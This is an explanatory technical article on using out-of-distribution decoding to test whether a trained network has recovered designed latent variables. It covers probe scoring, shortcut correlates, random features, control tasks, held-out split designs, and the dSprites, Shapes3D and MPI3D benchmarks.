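# Out-of-distribution decoding as a test of whether a learner has recovered a latent variable

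## What does it mean to say that a learner has recovered a variable?

Out-of-distribution decoding tests what a trained system has learned about the process that produced its data. Researchers build an artificial world from a few chosen quantities, such as the sizes and positions of objects, and train a neural network or other learner on data from that world. They then fit a small model to predict one of the quantities from the learner's internal activity, and check whether it still predicts well on data unlike the data they fitted it on. If it does, that counts as a sign that the learner has recovered the quantity. How strong a sign depends on what "recovered" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

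Suppose a program draws pictures of single objects on a plain background. Every object has a size from 1 to 10, a colour, and a shape, which is a square, an ellipse or a heart. The experimenters choose and record these three values, so they know the exact size of every object. Size, colour and shape are the designed variables, also called factors or latent variables. They are "latent" because the learner receives only the pixels, not the values behind them. The drawing program is called the generator. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) writes it as a function, x = g(y), where y is the list of factors and x is the picture. It assumes that two different lists never yield the same picture, so each picture determines the object's size, and a good enough learner could work it out from the pixels.

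The researchers then train a network on the pictures. Its task may have nothing to do with size. It might learn to sort objects by shape, or to rebuild a picture from a compressed version. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into a representation, a vector of activations that is often several hundred numbers long. These numbers aren't labeled. To find out whether they encode the object's size, the researchers freeze the encoder, run several thousand pictures through it, and fit a decoder, a small model that estimates the size from the representation. Researchers who study language models usually call the decoder a probe.

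Papers on image models also use "decoder" for the half of a network that turns an internal code back into a picture, as Schott and colleagues do when they describe earlier work on reconstruction. That component works in the same direction as the generator, towards pixels, whereas a decoder in the probing sense maps the representation to the variable. The experimenters add the probing decoder after training, so it is not part of the learner.

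### How researchers score a decoder

Most decoders are linear. A linear decoder multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

estimated size = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights that minimize the squared errors on the fitting pictures, often with a penalty on large weights. For a variable without a natural order, such as shape, the decoder computes one sum per shape and picks the shape with the highest sum.

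The decoder is kept simple because a powerful enough one could do the recognising by itself. The classic example, according to Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) in their review *Use and usability*, is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing to make it explicit. A linear decoder approximates what the next layer of a network, or the next brain area, could read off in a single step. Baker and colleagues note that this approximation is rough. Linearity may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too lenient, because neural connections are sparse. Schott and colleagues instead used a small nonlinear network to read the factors off some of their encoders.

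For shape, the usual score is accuracy, the fraction of test pictures on which the decoder picks the right answer. Size is a number, and here two scores are common. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the estimates follow the true sizes along a straight line, whatever that line's scale or starting point. R-squared also penalises estimates that are off in absolute terms:

R² = 1 − MSE / σ²

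MSE is the mean squared error on the test pictures, and σ² is the variance of the true sizes. A perfect decoder scores 1. A decoder that always outputs the average size has a mean squared error of σ², so it scores 0.

Nothing stops the score from falling below 0, because nothing stops a decoder from doing worse than the average. Suppose the test objects have sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder outputs three times the true size each time. The correlation is a perfect 1. The variance is 2, the mean squared error is 44, and R² comes to −21. (Schott and colleagues set negative values to 0 in their graphs and give the raw ones in an appendix, which is worth knowing when one of their bars sits on the floor.)

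A decoder fitted to a real network's features can partly track a variable in new data but get its scale wrong. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) rendered the same scene layouts in two drawing styles, fitted linear decoders for the positions of people and animals in one style, and applied them to the other. The average correlation was 0.65, but R² fell as low as −58.8 because the features had a different scale in the two styles. Rescaling the decoder's output using half of the pictures in the new style raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. Whether the decoder passes the test therefore depends on whether the experimenter allows rescaling, and reporting only the correlation would hide the error in scale.

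### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Test pictures are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the pictures the researchers used to fit the decoder. For example, if those pictures show objects of sizes 1 to 6 in every colour and shape, new pictures of objects of sizes 1 to 6 are also in-distribution.

Out-of-distribution pictures come from a distribution that differs from that of the fitting set in some way the experimenters can state. They might show objects of sizes 7 to 10. They might also show small squares and large hearts when the fitting set had only large squares and small hearts, so that only the pairing of size and shape is new. In the experiments of Schott and colleagues, the distribution of the factors changes between training and test while the generator g stays the same, so they can test whether a model has learned to undo g. A change of drawing style, by contrast,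 changes the generator itself. The term "out-of-distribution" is therefore of little use without a description of what changed.

All of this is easy to arrange in a synthetic world, because the experimenters control the generator and can produce any picture they want, including pictures they kept out of the fitting set.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who reports that a network has recovered size could mean any of these, from the weakest to the strongest:

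1. Decodable on familiar data: a decoder can read size off the representations of pictures like those on which the researchers fitted it.
2. Decodable throughout: one fixed decoder gives the right size from 1 to 10, in every colour and every shape.
3. Prominent: size accounts for much of the representation, so that a large part of the vector varies with it.
4. Used: the network relies on what its representation carries about size when it does its own task.

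An ordinary probing result supports only the claim that a property can be decoded on familiar data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high probe accuracy as correlational evidence that the property can be read from the activations. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) found researchers drawing stronger conclusions from such scores. Some took a high score to show that the representation was of high quality, others that the information was easy to extract, and many took a low score to show that the property was absent. Even the limited conclusion that size can be read from the activations doesn't strictly follow, because the decoder may be using another property that correlates with size in the pictures used to fit it.

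The claim that size is decodable throughout closes part of that gap. In Schott and colleagues' formal version, the learned function should invert the generator g over the whole space of factors, whereas a model fitted to a training set need only invert g on that set. It matters just as much that the decoder is fixed. If the experimenters could fit one decoder for hearts and another for large objects, they might find size decodable everywhere even if the learner had no common format for it. In the philosophy of language models, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar requirement. A candidate for a model's internal marker of belief should show "uniformity" across subject areas, as well as accuracy and logical coherence, partly because a uniform marker would let researchers identify beliefs in areas they had not examined. The paper treats uniformity as a matter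 of degree, and the same applies to size, since a decoder might work for sizes up to 8 and fail at 9.

Prominence is how much a variable shapes the representation as a whole. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model whose activations carry both the speaker's identity and the sounds of the words. A high decoding score for each shows that both are available, but not which one shapes the activations more. To measure this, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the regression, predicting the representation from the variables and calculating the share of its variance that the variables explain. In a small simulation with two variables, they trained the same network with and without a penalty on large weights. A linear decoder recovered the variables with an R² of 1.000 from both versions, but the variables explained 99% of the representation's variance with the penalty and 78%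 without it.

The gap between decoding accuracy and explained variance is much wider in DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder. Decoders for twelve position variables reached an average R² of 0.88, but together the variables explained only 18% of the variance. They could not have explained all of it, because twelve variables can account for at most twelve directions of a 768-number vector. In one of the two drawing styles, they explained about 35% of the maximum possible under that limit. From the smallest to the largest of three encoders in the same family, decoding R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance explained fell from 25.7% to 16.9%.

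A low share of the variance doesn't obviously count against recovery. An encoder that serves many purposes benefits from representing many things, and in the world of squares and hearts, a representation that carried all three variables faithfully would have to divide its variance among them. Prominence is a stronger claim than decodability, and many people who say "recovered" don't mean to claim prominence.

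A network can encode a variable perfectly without using it, as a toy case in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows. The right answer, Z, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network's last internal state is an exact copy of Z. The network turns that state into a score for each answer and outputs the answer with the higher score. The score for "0" is always 0, and the score for "1" is Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so the network always answers "0". A decoder can read Z from the internal state without error, even though the network's answer never depends on Z.

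Many philosophers hold that a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it. Harding's 2023 criteria, as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), include the requirement that the system use the information in its activations to perform its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three conditions: the activations correlate with the property, the model uses them, and they can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* disputes the need for the third condition, but does not treat correlation as sufficient. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that probing has a general problem because it relies on information rather than use, and that researchers can sometimes fix this by intervening on the activations and observing what the system does. Computer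 scientists tend to use the term more loosely, calling any vector a network computes from its input a representation of that input. Baker and colleagues consider both usages legitimate because they serve different research projects.

The four claims are only roughly in order of strength. A network could rely heavily on size even if size accounts for little of the variance. The strongest claim would then hold, but the one before it would fail. A network could also use size in a format that no linear decoder can read.

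Comparing learners requires choosing one of these meanings, and testing the natural abstraction hypothesis requires such a comparison. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits into a short summary, such as the energy, volume and number of particles of a gas in a box. He also proposed that a wide variety of learners converge on roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use. To test the convergence, he suggested training learners in a simulated environment with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside them. This requires a way to tell whether a learner has a given variable, which Wentworth listed as an unsolved problem. In a 2022 post, *The Pragmascope Idea*, he described an instrument that would take in a trained network and report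 its summaries. The network should then predict well where the reported concepts are involved and badly where concepts missing from the report are involved. Decodability on familiar data would not guarantee this, as the network that always answers "0" shows. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* still described the question of how a network represents the structure of its environment as wide open.

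An out-of-distribution test addresses the claim that size is decodable throughout. Experimenters apply one fixed decoder to parts of the world where it was not fitted, and a failure there is direct evidence against the claim, at least for that decoder. The test gives at most a hint about whether size is prominent in the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues expect a decoder to transfer well when the variables dominate the representation, but they treat transfer as a necessary sign of this, not a sufficient one. In their simulation, very wide untrained networks scored nearly as well out of distribution as trained ones, even though the variables explained only about a fifth of the untrained networks' variance. The test does not show whether the learner uses size, because the experimenters read the activations and never change them.

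## Why can a decoder be accurate on familiar data when the variable was not recovered?

A decoder can predict size accurately on familiar pictures even if the encoder has not learned size. The decoder may be reading another property that is correlated with size, the representation may be so rich that a linear decoder can read almost anything from it, or the decoder may have memorised labels during fitting. A change of distribution exposes some of these causes much better than others.

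### How correlates enter a synthetic world

The simplest way to create a shortcut correlate is to sample two designed variables together. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this with Trifeature, a pool of 100,000 pictures that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They matched every shape with a colour and chose how often the match would hold. For triangles matched with red, a probability of 0.5 meant that half were red and the rest took one of the other colours at random. At 0.1 colour carried no information about shape, and at 1 it determined the shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses handwritten digits in which 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 are red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 are green. Colour accounts for 25.43% of the variance of the raw data, so it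 is a large signal as well as a reliable one.

Other correlates are unplanned effects of the generator. If it draws white objects on black, larger objects cover more pixels, so the picture's total brightness follows size closely. Sampling size independently of colour and shape doesn't help, because the drawing step itself creates the link. Experimenters have to vary the brightness of the objects to break it. Text generators have the same problem. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on strings of balanced brackets to report properties such as the maximum nesting depth. String length correlated with those properties, and they had to control for it in their analysis.

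Label imbalance can inflate a decoder's accuracy even without a correlate of the variable. If only 10% of the pictures contain a heart, a decoder that always answers "no heart" is right 90% of the time. Imbalance also affects the encoder. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on features present in either 50% or 10% of the examples. The networks learned all the features perfectly, but the rarer ones explained less of the variance in the representation than common ones of equal difficulty.

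### Why the fit favours the cleaner signal

Suppose size z and brightness s each have variance 1 and correlate at r = 0.9. The representation contains two relevant numbers. One is size plus random noise of variance v = 0.5, and the other is brightness without noise. On its own, the noisy size signal predicts size with an R² of 1/(1 + v) = 0.67. Brightness on its own does better, with r² = 0.81. Least squares combines the two with these weights:

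weight on noisy size = (1 − r²) / (1 + v − r²) = 0.19 / 0.69 = 0.275

weight on brightness = v r / (1 + v − r²) = 0.45 / 0.69 = 0.652

On familiar pictures no linear decoder does better, so the heavy weight on brightness is no mistake there. Now keep the weights fixed and let the correlation in the test pictures be some other number, ρ. The decoder's error is z − 0.275(z + noise) − 0.652s, and its mean square is

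MSE = 0.725² + 0.275² × 0.5 + 0.652² − 2 × 0.725 × 0.652 × ρ ≈ 0.988 − 0.945ρ

Since size has variance 1, R² is 1 − MSE, or about 0.012 + 0.945ρ. Nearly all of the score depends on the correlation. Suppose a second encoder kept only brightness. Its best decoder multiplies brightness by 0.9 and has an R² of −0.81 + 1.8ρ.

| Correlation in the test pictures | R², noisy size and brightness | R², brightness only |
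|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (familiar) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.01 | −0.81 |
| −0.9 (reversed) | −0.84 | −2.43 |

On familiar pictures, the two encoders score almost the same, although one of them has no information about size beyond what brightness provides. A shift exposes the reliance on brightness in both only if it changes the correlation between size and brightness. Both scores would stay high under a new drawing style that preserved that correlation.

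Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) work through a similar Gaussian case in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. A nuisance variable rises with the label in training and falls with it at test, and the best predictor for the training data does worse at test than one that ignores its inputs. They also explain that additional familiar data would not reveal the problem, because the relationship between the label and the inputs is fixed within any single distribution.

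If the size signal in the example had no noise, v would be 0, and least squares would put no weight on brightness. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a max-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, can put weight on a correlate even when the variable's own features separate the classes perfectly. Under mild conditions, logistic regression, a common choice for probes, ends up at the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough.

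An example with four pictures shows why. Each picture is a pair of numbers, the size signal followed by brightness. The large objects are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the small ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A boundary that uses only the size signal sorts them correctly, with the nearest pictures at a distance of 1. The sign of the two numbers' sum also sorts them correctly, but puts every picture √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Max-margin fitting therefore produces the sum rule. This happens because brightness agrees with size for the pictures nearest the size-only boundary, which is the condition in the proof. A new large but dark object at (1, −2) has a sum of −1, so the classifier labels it small.

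Probes on trained networks show the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear probes for a concept are often highly accurate while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it. For comparison, it fits deliberately misaligned probes that detect only such features. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when language-model probes for a writer's language proficiency are tested on new data, and attributes the drop to the probes' tendency to fit the language and topic of the texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes for whether a statement is true fail on changes as simple as negation.

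### Which of two cues a network keeps

The calculation took the noise on size as given. In a real network, that noise depends on what the encoder keeps. When one cue is enough for the training task, the encoder often keeps the easier one.

Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on Trifeature images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. A linear decoder applied to the untrained networks gave the same order. Training sometimes made the harder feature less decodable than it had been before.

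A network can rely on an easier cue even when that cue is less reliable. In another of their experiments, the input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the string held an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half held a hard cue that required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy cue even when that cue agreed only 80% of the time. The hard cue could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones, so the information seems to have been mostly gone rather than stored in a format too complex for a linear decoder.

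Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature that such experiments mix: predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it). They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle larger. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. The number of pixels an object covers can therefore bias a network towards it without changing any correlation. In their simulations without images, linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it stronger. A linear decoder relies on a correlate because it is predictive in the fitting data, but a deep encoder may rely on one more than its predictivity justifies.

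*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case, the MNIST-CIFAR dataset. Shah and colleagues built it by joining a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other, so either half was enough to identify the class. None of the networks they trained used the photograph, even with larger models, regularization or adversarial training. The 2026 paper reports a way to get networks to use the photographs.

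When the training task requires both features, a network can learn both and still represent them unequally. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report several statistically independent features through separate outputs, and the networks usually reached over 95% accuracy on every one. One easy feature was the value of a single input, and a hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The representation contained both, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance. Training the hard feature first reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. *Representation biases* (2025) gives another reason for the gap besides learning order. A network can compute a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas all natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent.

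A decoder needs large weights to read a variable from a low-variance direction, and the usual penalty discourages large weights. If a correlate accounts for more of the variance, a penalised decoder may use the correlate instead, even though the network represents the variable accurately.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. In one image experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they still learned colour faster. The amount and order of the training data also matter. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a complex feature is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels enough to offset its own length. They predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and their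 experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark matched this prediction. More data may still not make a network more reliable, because the complex feature may itself be an unreliable cue from the surroundings. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) finds that networks which see a highly predictive texture early in training score well on matched data but often fail when texture and object disagree. Making texture less predictive early on helped, but later fine-tuning on shortcut-rich data could quickly undo the benefit.

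### Random features that allow almost any readout

A decoder can also succeed with no shortcut correlate and an untrained encoder. Lampinen and colleagues decoded their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network, and Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Kutluozen and colleagues give a general explanation in a proposition derived from earlier theory on random features.

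Imagine a representation made of d numbers, each computed from the picture by a function drawn at random and never trained. The proposition says that if d is large enough, there is very probably a linear decoder that recovers the designed variables from these numbers with as small an average error as one likes. Formally, for k variables, an allowed mean squared error ε and an allowed chance of failure δ, it is enough that

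d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

K is a bound on how large each random function can get, and R measures how complicated the variables are as functions of the picture. For one variable with K = 1 and R² = 10, if we allow an error of 0.05 and a 10% chance of failure, 10 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 2,000 random features are enough. Two such variables would need 4,000.

The main assumption is that every designed variable belongs to a particular family of functions, with a norm of at most R. The random functions define a kernel, which measures how similar two pictures are, and the family is this kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It consists of the functions that one can write as a weighted average over all the random functions that might have been drawn. Roughly, size must vary smoothly with the picture, in the sense that the kernel defines. The formal version also assumes that the kernel is continuous and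 bounded and that the random functions are drawn independently.

The proof estimates a population average from a sample, as an opinion poll does. Size is a weighted average over the whole population of random functions, and the representation holds a sample of d of them, so the same weighted average over the sample is close to the true size. For a single variable, the squared error of this estimate is at most K²R²/d on average over the draws. Summing over the k variables and applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives the bound on d.

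The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only once there are enough features, and a variable with a large R may need far more than real encoders have. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat it as an empirical question whether ordinary encoders are wide enough for the guarantee to matter. In their two-variable simulation, an untrained network needed a width of only about 100, whereas untrained DINOv3, with 768 features, still fell well short of the pretrained version. The proposition also guarantees only that good weights exist, not that a regression on a few thousand pictures will find them.

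An out-of-distribution test is an unreliable check on whether the variable was recovered, because a sufficiently wide random representation can pass it. The error bound in the proof holds for each picture separately, and the weights it uses don't depend on which pictures are common. A decoder with those weights would therefore also work on unfamiliar pictures, as long as the smoothness assumption covers them. A fitted decoder can still fail on them, because the familiar pictures may leave some of its weights poorly determined. The random-initialization baseline is a more direct check. It fits the same decoder to an untrained network of the same architecture, which shows how much of the score is available without training.

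### When the decoder memorises the labels

A flexible decoder may also memorize the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using the language model ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew a verb tag, every "cat" in the corpus counted as a verb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a decoder can predict them accurately only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

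A linear decoder scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A decoder with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have reached nearly the same score by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by just 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such decoders, did not reliably increase selectivity.

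The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear decoders were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from how easily a decoder can identify individual words there.

A shift to new words would expose this memorising. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occurred in the fitting data, plus chance on the rest. On a test set of entirely new words, control accuracy would drop to chance, and a decoder that had only memorised the real tags would also lose its advantage. New sentences built from familiar words would not be enough to expose the memorising. In a synthetic world, the corresponding test uses combinations or values that the decoder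 has never seen.

Later work disputed what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. The best possible model for the control task therefore only has to memorise each word's tag, so the control task is a poor match for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite. It attributed the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. A representation that makes each word easy to identify helps with the control task, so part of the control accuracy comes from the representation.

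Researchers still use control tasks, in which a decoder is trained on randomly assigned labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a standard baseline, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tags. But a decoder can have high selectivity and still rely on a property that is only correlated with the variable. For example, a linear decoder that reads brightness instead of size would look selective because it would fail on randomly assigned labels.

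Researchers can control for a correlate if they know which one to suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to hidden states from successive positions in a model's chain of reasoning, to predict whether patching in each state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

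## How are out-of-distribution tests of a decoder built?

A decoder that reads brightness instead of size makes errors only on pictures where brightness doesn't track size. The main decision in building an out-of-distribution test is therefore which pictures to leave out when fitting the decoder. Researchers use several standard designs, which rule out different explanations for a high score.

### Which pictures to hold out

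In a compositional split, every size and every shape occurs in the fitting set, but some pairings of the two do not. Suppose experimenters fit a decoder for size on hearts of sizes 1 to 5 and squares of sizes 6 to 10, then test it on large hearts and small squares. A decoder that uses only shape, predicting 3 for every heart and 8 for every square, has an R² of 0.76 on the familiar pairings and −2.27 on the held-out ones. A good held-out score therefore rules out reliance on shape, but not on brightness, because brightness increases with size for both shapes. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), a measure from neuroscience, applies the same design to the conditions of a task.

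An interpolation split leaves gaps inside the range of a variable. The experimenters might fit on sizes 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10, and test on 3, 6 and 9. This is a mild test. A decoder that has memorised its fitting pictures and returns the answer for the most similar one is off by only 1 and still has an R² of 0.83. A decoder that relies on brightness also passes easily, since an object of size 6 is brighter than one of size 5 and darker than one of size 7.

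An extrapolation split withholds one end of the range, for example by fitting the decoder on sizes 1 to 6 and testing it on sizes 7 to 10. Suppose a linear decoder relies on brightness, which grows with the object's area, the square of its size. A straight line from area to size fits well for sizes 1 to 6, with an R² of 0.96, but it overshoots for larger sizes and gives an estimate of 15.1 for an object of size 10. The decoder fails the test only because the relationship between area and size is nonlinear. A decoder that relied on the length of the outline would pass, because that length is proportional to size. A linear decoder may also fail above size 6 when its input does represent size faithfully, if the encoder represents it on a nonlinear scale.

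If the experimenters suspect a particular correlate, they can change its correlation with the variable. For brightness, they could draw the objects in different shades, so that large objects are usually bright in the fitting set, and then test on pictures where size and shade are unrelated or where the large objects are the dark ones. In the earlier calculation, R² fell to about 0 when the correlation between size and brightness disappeared, and well below 0 when it reversed. A reversal is easier to interpret because it pushes the estimates in a wrong direction that the experimenters can predict beforehand. With no correlation, a poor score might only mean that the decoder is noisy on new pictures. Neither version tests correlates that the experimenters haven't thought of.

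An environment shift keeps the objects' sizes the same and changes something else, such as drawing the objects as outlines instead of filled shapes. Kutluozen and colleagues did this with their two drawing styles. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) went from simulated images of a robot finger and a cube to photographs of the real robot. Such a shift can rule out correlates that exist in only one style, but not those that exist in both, such as the amount of ink, since a large outline also contains more ink than a small one.

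Whether a change counts as an environment shift depends on which variable the experimenters score. Dittadi and colleagues also tested on cubes of new colours, but they scored only the other variables, such as the cube's position and the angles of the finger's joints. The new colours were therefore an environment shift, but the same pictures would have been an interpolation or extrapolation split if they had scored colour.

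### How much of the grid the fitting set covers

If a world has k variables with n values each, it has nᵏ combinations. Ten sizes, ten colours and ten shapes make 1,000. A much smaller set can still show the effect of every value. The experimenters pick one combination as an anchor, say a red square of size 1, and change one variable at a time. Each variable has n − 1 other values, so this takes

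1 + k(n − 1)

combinations, or 28 for k = 3 and n = 10. With six variables, the full grid has a million combinations and the small set has 55.

Adding more drawings of the same 28 combinations makes a dataset larger but doesn't increase its coverage. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data and the coverage of combinations separately, and found that generalization to new combinations depended more on the diversity of the data than on its quantity.

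The 28 combinations are enough to determine the representations of the other 972 if every variable contributes its own separate part. A change in size then has the same effect in every colour, and the effects of different changes add up. The same group gives the formula in Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Their proofs concern variables with two values and cover fitting sets made of either an anchor with k single changes or any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations. The second kind has one more than half of all combinations. Exactly half contain a small object, so the set must also include a large one, and the same holds for every other variable. With ten values per variable, an arbitrary set needs 901 of the 1,000 combinations to guarantee that every size occurs.

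Researchers follow different rules about what a fitting set must contain. Uselis and colleagues list several of them:

- Every value of every variable must occur. They attribute this rule to Mahajan and colleagues.
- The set must contain a random 70% of all combinations. They attribute this rule to Schott and colleagues, whose own paper puts only about 30% of the images in the training set and draws them at random only for a baseline.
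- At least two values of each concept must occur, which is the rule in their own 2025 study. A decoder can't learn the effect of a change in colour from pictures that are all red.

Requiring every value to occur does not prevent the variables from being correlated. Ten pictures can meet the requirement on the grid of 1,000 if the first size always comes with the first colour and the first shape, the second size with the second colour and the second shape, and so on. The three variables are then perfectly correlated, and a decoder for size and a decoder for colour would fit the data equally well. Size and colour are also correlated in the anchor set, though less strongly, because every size above 1 occurs only in red. If red is colour 1 and the other colours are numbered from 2 to 10, the correlation is −0.34.

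Fitting on a random 70% of the combinations has the opposite problem, because a good score then shows little more than that the decoder works on familiar data. Each held-out combination has 27 neighbours that differ from it in a single variable, and on average about 19 of these are in the fitting set. For a held-out heart of size 5, there is a 91% chance that the fitting set contains the same heart in size 4 or size 6. The fitting set also almost certainly contains every pairing of size and colour. Any correlate of size has the same relationship with size in both sets, because both are random draws from the same grid.

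A sparser random sample makes the test harder. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained on a random 10% of the combinations and tested on the other 90%. On the grid of 1,000, a random 10% would leave out about a third of all pairings of size and colour. But the real datasets have much finer grids. In the version of dSprites that they used, a held-out picture has 78 neighbours that differ in one variable, about eight of which are in the training set. Most of those eight differ from the held-out picture only in the object's position, by a little or a lot.

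A structured split removes entire pairings from the grid in blocks, so the held-out pictures are further from the nearest ones used to fit the decoder. Kutluozen and colleagues withheld half of the joint combinations of two variables. With ten sizes and ten colours, this would remove 50 of the 100 pairings, in every shape.

### Three benchmark datasets and their splits

Much of the evidence on images comes from the datasets dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, each of which has one picture for every combination of its variables. The table lists their contents and the values that Schott and colleagues withheld for their extrapolation splits.

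| Dataset | Pictures | Variables (number of values) | Withheld for extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 rendered black-and-white images of flat shapes | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | top 2 scales, top 8 orientations, top 7 positions on each axis |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 rendered images of a solid object in a room | floor, wall and object colour (10 each), object size (8), object type (4), viewing angle (15) | top 2 values of each colour, top 2 sizes, top 3 angles |
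| MPI3D | 1,036,800 images of an object on a robotic finger, in real and simulated versions | colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), position on two axes (40 each) | last colour, height and background colour, top 4 positions on each axis |

A picture goes into the test set if any of its variables has a withheld value, so withholding a modest share of each variable's values can remove most of the pictures from training. In dSprites, the training set keeps 4 of the 6 scales, 32 of the 40 orientations and 25 of the 32 positions on each axis. That leaves 4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32, or 32.6%, of the pictures for training. The interpolation split withholds the same number of values from inside the range, including every fifth orientation.

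In the composition split, by contrast, the dSprites training set contains only pictures with one of the first four orientations, or one of the first three positions on either axis, which make up 26.1% of the dataset. A heart in the middle of the picture therefore appears in training only in the first four orientations, while hearts near two of the edges appear in all forty.

Leaving out combinations creates correlations that the full grid doesn't have, as Schott and colleagues point out. These correlations can be large. In MPI3D, the composition split depends only on the horizontal and vertical positions, and a training picture must have one of the first six positions on at least one axis. The two positions therefore have a correlation of −0.58 in the training set and 0 in the test set. A compositional split of this kind thus also tests a model with a correlation removed. If a model used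 the vertical position to help predict the horizontal one in training, its predictions would be less accurate in the test.

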